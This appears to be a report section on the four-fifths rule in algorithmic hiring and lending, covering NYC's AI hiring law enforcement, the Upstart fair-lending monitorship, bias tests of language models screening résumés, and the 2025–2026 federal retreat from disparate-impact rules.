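The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

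The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but a low impact ratio would still not violate the law.

### Searching for less discriminatory lending models

US fair-lending rules have also generally covered disparate impact, so many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that performs about as well as the current one but has a smaller gap between groups. This search has the same form as Zafar and colleagues' formula for business necessity.

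The best-documented search involved Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning to decide on loans. Upstart and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, first compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness and found that Upstart approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It treated this gap as a reason to look for alternative models, not as a violation in itself. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality.

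The third report identified an alternative that would probably have been viable and reduced the disparity. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended applying the same search to the new version. The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model was a close proxy for race or another protected attribute, so removing an obvious proxy was not an option.

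The monitorship ended in disagreement about how much performance a lender must be willing to give up. The monitor, Relman Colfax, wanted the comparison between models to allow for uncertainty about their future performance. Suppose the current model's accuracy is 80%, give or take one percentage point, and the alternative's is 79.5%. A lender that allows for uncertainty might consider the two comparable rather than reject the alternative for its lower estimate. Upstart objected that the monitor's alternative would make its models unacceptably less accurate and proposed one of its own. The monitor did not validate the company's claims for that model, according to the joint announcement Upstart published. The reports describe the search for an alternative in detail but do not show how one affected actual borrowers.

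Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, address how to turn the legal requirement into a technical procedure. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely quantitative definition of such an algorithm cannot work and that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness. They identify mathematical and computational limits on the search, but think companies and plaintiffs can still search in practice.

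Lenders' methods vary widely, and participants interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) partly blamed regulators for not specifying how to test for disparities. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. A lender that does this has to check the chosen model's disparity again on separate records.

### Language models that screen résumés

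Recent tests of language models use real or invented résumés in simulated hiring decisions. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested several models in 2024, and *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses their data. For each scenario, it divides the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's. The average ratio for the model GritLM was 0.763, just below four-fifths. The paper also classifies each scenario as harmful or not, and estimates with 95% confidence that between 54% and 57% were harmful.

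That narrow range reflects only sampling error within the experiment. The paper attributes the remaining uncertainty to how little is known about résumé screening in practice. Dividing the lowest group's rate by the highest also tends to push the ratio below 1 even when a model treats everyone alike, because the groups' rates differ by chance.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tested language models as agents that make decisions rather than only give scores. It used 24 invented profiles and varied the names to suggest different races and sexes. Only one of 34 combinations of model and test condition had an impact ratio below 0.8. In that case, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet selected 64.6% of candidates with names typical of Black women and 50.0% of those with names typical of white men, a ratio of 0.774. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.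 According to the paper, however, 24 hand-picked profiles do not represent a population of applicants, and the result is not a finding about any deployed system.

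## The rule's legal standing and the lawfulness of engineering to it, 2015 to 2026

An employer can break US discrimination law even if its classifier meets the four-fifths rule, and the method it uses to meet the rule may also be unlawful. Since 2025 the federal government has turned against the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing it were unconstitutional, and on December 8 the EEOC rescinded them. Congress has not changed the statute, so workers can still sue over a practice that has a disparate impact.

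### Whether 80% means compliance

Many computing papers use "disparate impact" to mean the ratio. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, call this an imperfect synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole. The ratio belongs only to the first of the three steps in a disparate-impact case. Watkins and colleagues argue that the computing version also adds a sense of what is permitted or required, which the original rule did not have. Developers then built that version into popular fairness toolkits.

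The confusion extends beyond computer scientists. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) compare US and European law in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, and write that a ratio below 80% indicates a discriminatory situation under the EEOC's guide. But under the 1978 Guidelines, such a ratio indicated adverse impact, which an employer could justify. The researchers also point out that US plaintiffs must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity, a requirement with no equivalent in Europe.

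Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Pauline Kim, a law professor, criticise the rule in more detail in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024). They call it a crude screening device that flags some harmless practices and misses others that deserve scrutiny. More robust comparisons of selection rates share some of its limits, and none measures whether a selection method picks people who do the job well. Raghavan and Kim also see problems when developers use these tests as targets, because this encourages gaming.

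Tools that screen thousands of people can pass the four-fifths rule and fail a significance test by a wide margin. Suppose a vendor trains a classifier to reach a ratio of exactly 0.8. It then screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selects 5,000 of the men and 4,000 of the women. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√[0.45 × 0.55 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)] ≈ 0.007

The difference of 0.10 is about 14 standard errors, and significance at the .05 level requires only about two. With these rates, about 190 applicants in each group are enough to reach it. A developer who aims for exactly 0.8 therefore gives future plaintiffs strong statistical evidence if many people apply. In small samples the opposite can happen, and a ratio below 0.8 may not be statistically significant.

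A good ratio at the end of a hiring process does not excuse a bad one at an earlier step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates, so the final result favored Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this result was not a defense against a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the exam. An employer that screens applicants with one model and ranks those who pass with another has to check both models.

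The rule's defenders can reply that a simple number prompts people to check for disparities. An employer can calculate the ratio before using a model, without waiting years for job performance data, and a low result gives the developer a reason to try another model. Pymetrics did this for each job, although some of its models still had adverse impact among real applicants. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis for employers, recommends regular checks of selection outcomes on similar grounds. An employer that finds a disparity early has time to ask whether the practice is job-related and to look for alternatives. These are good reasons to measure the ratio, but they do not justify stopping at 0.8 when another model would reach 0.9 and predict performance equally well.

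### When a method uses the protected attribute

Two parts of Title VII limit what an employer may do to raise the ratio. The general prohibition on disparate treatment, which the Supreme Court applied in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, covers all selection methods. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores or cutoffs by group applies only to employment-related tests, and it remains unsettled whether a classifier's score is the result of such a test. The argument that it is seems strong for a model that scores games or written questions, and weaker for one that reads application forms.

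The methods differ in when they use the protected attribute:

| Method | Uses the attribute for each decision? | Risk under the 1991 ban, if the classifier is a test | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | High, because the ban names different cutoffs | High |
| Score repair | Yes | High, because it adjusts scores | High |
| Feature repair | Yes | High for test scores, arguable for other features | High |
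| Covariance limit or reduction, group-blind | No | Lower, because one formula scores everyone | Disputed |
| Reweighing or relabelling training data | No, if the classifier is group-blind | Lower, for the same reason | Disputed |

Feldman and colleagues' invented SAT scores show why repair is so open to legal challenge. If a woman and a man both score 550, repair changes her score to 475 and his to 700. An employer that did this to a hiring test would be adjusting scores by sex, whatever its reason.

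The 1991 ban less clearly covers repairing years of experience, because the employer changes an input rather than a test result. But the new value changes the classifier's score, so two applicants with the same record still receive different scores because of their sex. Even if the ban did not apply, the rejected applicant could claim disparate treatment.

In constrained training, sex or race influences the choice of formula, which the employer then applies to everyone. Supporters of this approach can rely on the *Ricci* majority's statement that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven acted only after the firefighters had taken the exams.

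Timing therefore matters for a classifier too. An employer that sets a covariance limit before anyone applies is like a test designer. If it scores this year's applicants, dislikes the ratio, retrains the model and rescores the same people, it is much closer to New Haven. However, the majority's passage does not settle whether a designer may aim for a numerical ratio, and the same majority condemned decisions made because of race.

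### Four views from legal scholars

Law professors started to examine these methods in detail around 2020. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned that courts would probably treat the methods as affirmative action and that many could violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Most of the methods rely on fixed numerical weights for race, which courts had rejected in university admissions cases. Ho and Xiang found a better legal basis in government contracting cases, which allowed numerical remedies for an organisation's own past discrimination. A developer would then have to match the size of the correction to that discrimination, which a fixed target of 80% would not do.

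Jason Bent was more optimistic in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), concluding that both Title VII and the Constitution left room for race-aware design. The Supreme Court had allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), provided the plans were temporary and flexible and did not unnecessarily harm other workers.

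Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argued that using race inside an algorithm is not always disparate treatment, especially when it makes predictions more accurate. Suppose gaps in employment predict poor performance among men but not among women. A model given each applicant's sex can ignore the gaps in women's records, but without that information it has to treat gaps the same way for everyone. Hellman's argument fits such a model better than it fits repair, which usually reduces accuracy.

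In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim objected to starting the analysis with affirmative action. A developer has to choose labels, features and training records, so no neutral version of the model exists that white applicants are entitled to keep. Some race-aware choices therefore discriminate against nobody and need no special justification. For example, a developer who discovers that managers' ratings undervalue Black employees could replace the ratings with a better measure of performance.

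Kim's argument is more persuasive for that kind of correction than for the p-percent rule, because a covariance limit changes the selection rates whether or not the labels are wrong. When the limit does this by favoring long hair, as in Lipton and colleagues' simulation, a developer would have trouble saying it removed an error.

All four works came out before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The decision made Bent's position harder to defend as applied to public bodies, but it left open remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, which is close to the basis Ho and Xiang preferred.

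### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute about selective middle-school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. The county had changed its admissions rules, partly by comparing pupils' test results with those of pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. The new rules do not mention race. A group that includes many Asian American parents alleges that the county adopted them to reduce Asian American pupils' share of places.

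A group-blind classifier trained with a covariance limit raises the same legal question. It applies one rule to everyone, but its developer chose that rule to change the groups' selection rates. If that purpose makes a neutral rule racial discrimination, removing race from the classifier's inputs will not protect a public employer. The case concerns the Constitution, which does not bind private companies the way Title VII does, but lower courts would probably look to the decision when interpreting Title VII.

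The Justice Department has already taken the stricter view. Its Office of Legal Counsel wrote in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas applied a similar standard to companies' workforce statistics in an interview for NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), saying that a company breaks the law if the data motivate its decisions even in part. Training a model to reach a certain impact ratio for race would be hard to defend under either standard.

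The Court may also have to decide how to measure harm. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld neutral admissions rules at a selective high school in Virginia. Under the new rules, the share of offers going to Asian American applicants had fallen from 73% to 54%. But these applicants made up about 49% of the pool, so their selection rate was still about 1.26 times everyone else's, and the court found no disparate impact on them. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the appeals court's approach would permit intentional discrimination against any group that continued to do well.

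The four-fifths rule does not require equal selection rates, so a court's finding can depend on which rates it compares. Suppose training lowers men's selection rate from 26% to 20% and raises women's from 8% to 16%. The ratio of women's rate to men's is now 0.8, which satisfies the rule, but men still have the higher rate. A court comparing the two groups after the change would find no disadvantage to men, while one comparing men's rates before and after would find a loss of six percentage points.

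### The government's case against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump rejected disparate-impact liability in Executive Order 14281. According to the order, this liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The administration told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. The department reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that Congress never extended it to unintended effects. Title VII differs because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991.

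On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on Title VII that the EEOC had requested. The Office reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability for unequal results will watch the racial totals and make decisions to change them. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office argues that the government may not pressure employers into doing so either. To keep Title VII constitutional, it would restrict disparate-impact claims to practices that reveal a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

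The Office sets three limits on such claims:

- An employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and diploma requirements are presumptively job-related.
- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or other practices did not.
- The plaintiff must identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer equally well, including in cost.

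The Office also objected to the Guidelines' requirements for validation studies. It counted 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test results with job performance, 25 for one that measures an underlying trait, and 19 for one that samples the content of the job. In its view, these requirements go beyond Title VII and push employers toward race-based decisions to avoid the expense. It did not rule out statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

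Under these limits, a loss of accuracy would decide many cases about classifiers. An employer could reject an alternative model as less effective if it were half a percentage point less accurate. The Office adds that the employer's judgment should prevail when an alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. A plaintiff would need evidence like that from Auerbach and colleagues' test, which looks for an alternative that is fairer and at least as accurate.

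An employer that refuses such an alternative could face an inference of discrimination, but adopting it because it narrows a racial gap looks like acting for the purpose that the Office condemns.

### The critics' replies

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal published on July 1, 2026 by EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials and practitioners that includes former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang. The group argues that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination and since 1964 has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. It adds that the idea of practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" contradicts the statute, which requires employers to show that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

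EEO Leaders also dispute the Office's use of precedent. The Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, although the majority found a way to apply disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims together. The Office's other main authority, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), concerned the use of race in drawing congressional districts. The former officials also say that the Office identifies no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers into race-based decisions.

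History partly supports the government on that last point. Some employers expected within-group scoring to protect them from discrimination claims, and New Haven discarded its exams partly because it feared such a claim. But Congress and the Supreme Court rejected these practices without ending disparate-impact liability.

The Office's first limit is the hardest to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* It lists high school graduation among the requirements that are presumptively job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in that case. The Office responds that the circumstances at Duke Power suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

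EEO Leaders also call disparate-impact law one of the few legal protections that make employers examine automated decision systems for unjustified barriers. They fear that the Office's standard would let employers use unvalidated screening tools. A presumption that a test is job-related makes more sense for a typing test than for a model that learned its criteria from past records.

### The EEOC's rescissions

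The EEOC began by voting on June 29, 2026, to rescind its 1979 affirmative action guidelines. Employers had been able to defend a voluntary program by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, but they lost that defense when the rescission took effect on July 6, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). This weakens one of the protections an employer might have claimed for a race-aware algorithm, although *Weber* and *Johnson* remain Supreme Court precedent.

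In early July the EEOC announced that it would also rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) explains that the agency split the work into two rulemakings, one for the interpretive parts, on how to assess adverse impact and validate a test, and one for the duty to keep records of selection procedures and their effects. The EEOC gave little explanation beyond noting that the Guidelines predate the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It had also said it would rely on disparate-impact theories as little as possible.

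The EEOC rescinded the Guidelines on December 8, 2026 (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, WGAU, 2026). TrustList reports that the vote was 2–1 and that the rescission covered the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. That scope matches the first of the two rulemakings announced in July.

At the same meeting, the commissioners voted 2–1 to stop requiring annual workforce reports by race and sex from employers with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50. The EEO-1 reports covered employees rather than applicants, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio from them, but investigators used them to decide which employers to examine. Lucas argued that the reports encourage people to assume that any disparity comes from discrimination, and that companies respond by managing their workforce numbers, sometimes with illegal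 quotas. The agency can still demand data in individual investigations.

Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, voted against ending the reports. "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove," she said. She gave the example of a waste management company accused of rejecting qualified women for jobs as truck drivers. Its reports showed that it had employed one woman among about 50 workers over four years. According to Seyfarth, she had argued in an earlier debate on the proposal that demographic data are also necessary for disparate-impact analyses and validation studies.

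Repair and constrained training both need data on race and sex. Employers have relied on the federal reporting and record-keeping rules as their legal basis for asking applicants and employees for this information. If fewer of them ask, fewer will be able to calculate an impact ratio or correct it.

### What remains in force

Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the EEOC's priorities. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Only Congress can amend the statute, and only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions or settle whether this part of Title VII is constitutional.

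Without the Guidelines, an employer can no longer point to a current EEOC standard under which a ratio above 0.8 is generally acceptable. Plaintiffs can still present selection rates and significance tests, which courts used alongside the four-fifths rule for decades. The end of the federal rule could hurt employers in private suits over tools that screen many thousands of people, because even a ratio of 0.9 may be statistically significant at that scale. According to the Daily Report analysis, an employer that buys a hiring tool also remains the most likely defendant, because it makes the decision that the applicant challenges.

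State and local laws add further duties. According to the same analysis, California and New Jersey are among the states that have enacted or proposed requirements for AI hiring tools, such as bias tests, record-keeping and notices to applicants. Some jurisdictions expressly prohibit AI tools with an unjustified disparate impact. New York City's Local Law 144 remains in force.

California and Illinois also collect workforce data. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*, California requires pay reports by race, ethnicity and sex from private employers with at least 100 workers, including at least one in the state. Since January 2026, the penalty for a first failure to file has been $100 per employee. A national employer may therefore have to keep collecting data that federal officials no longer want reported.
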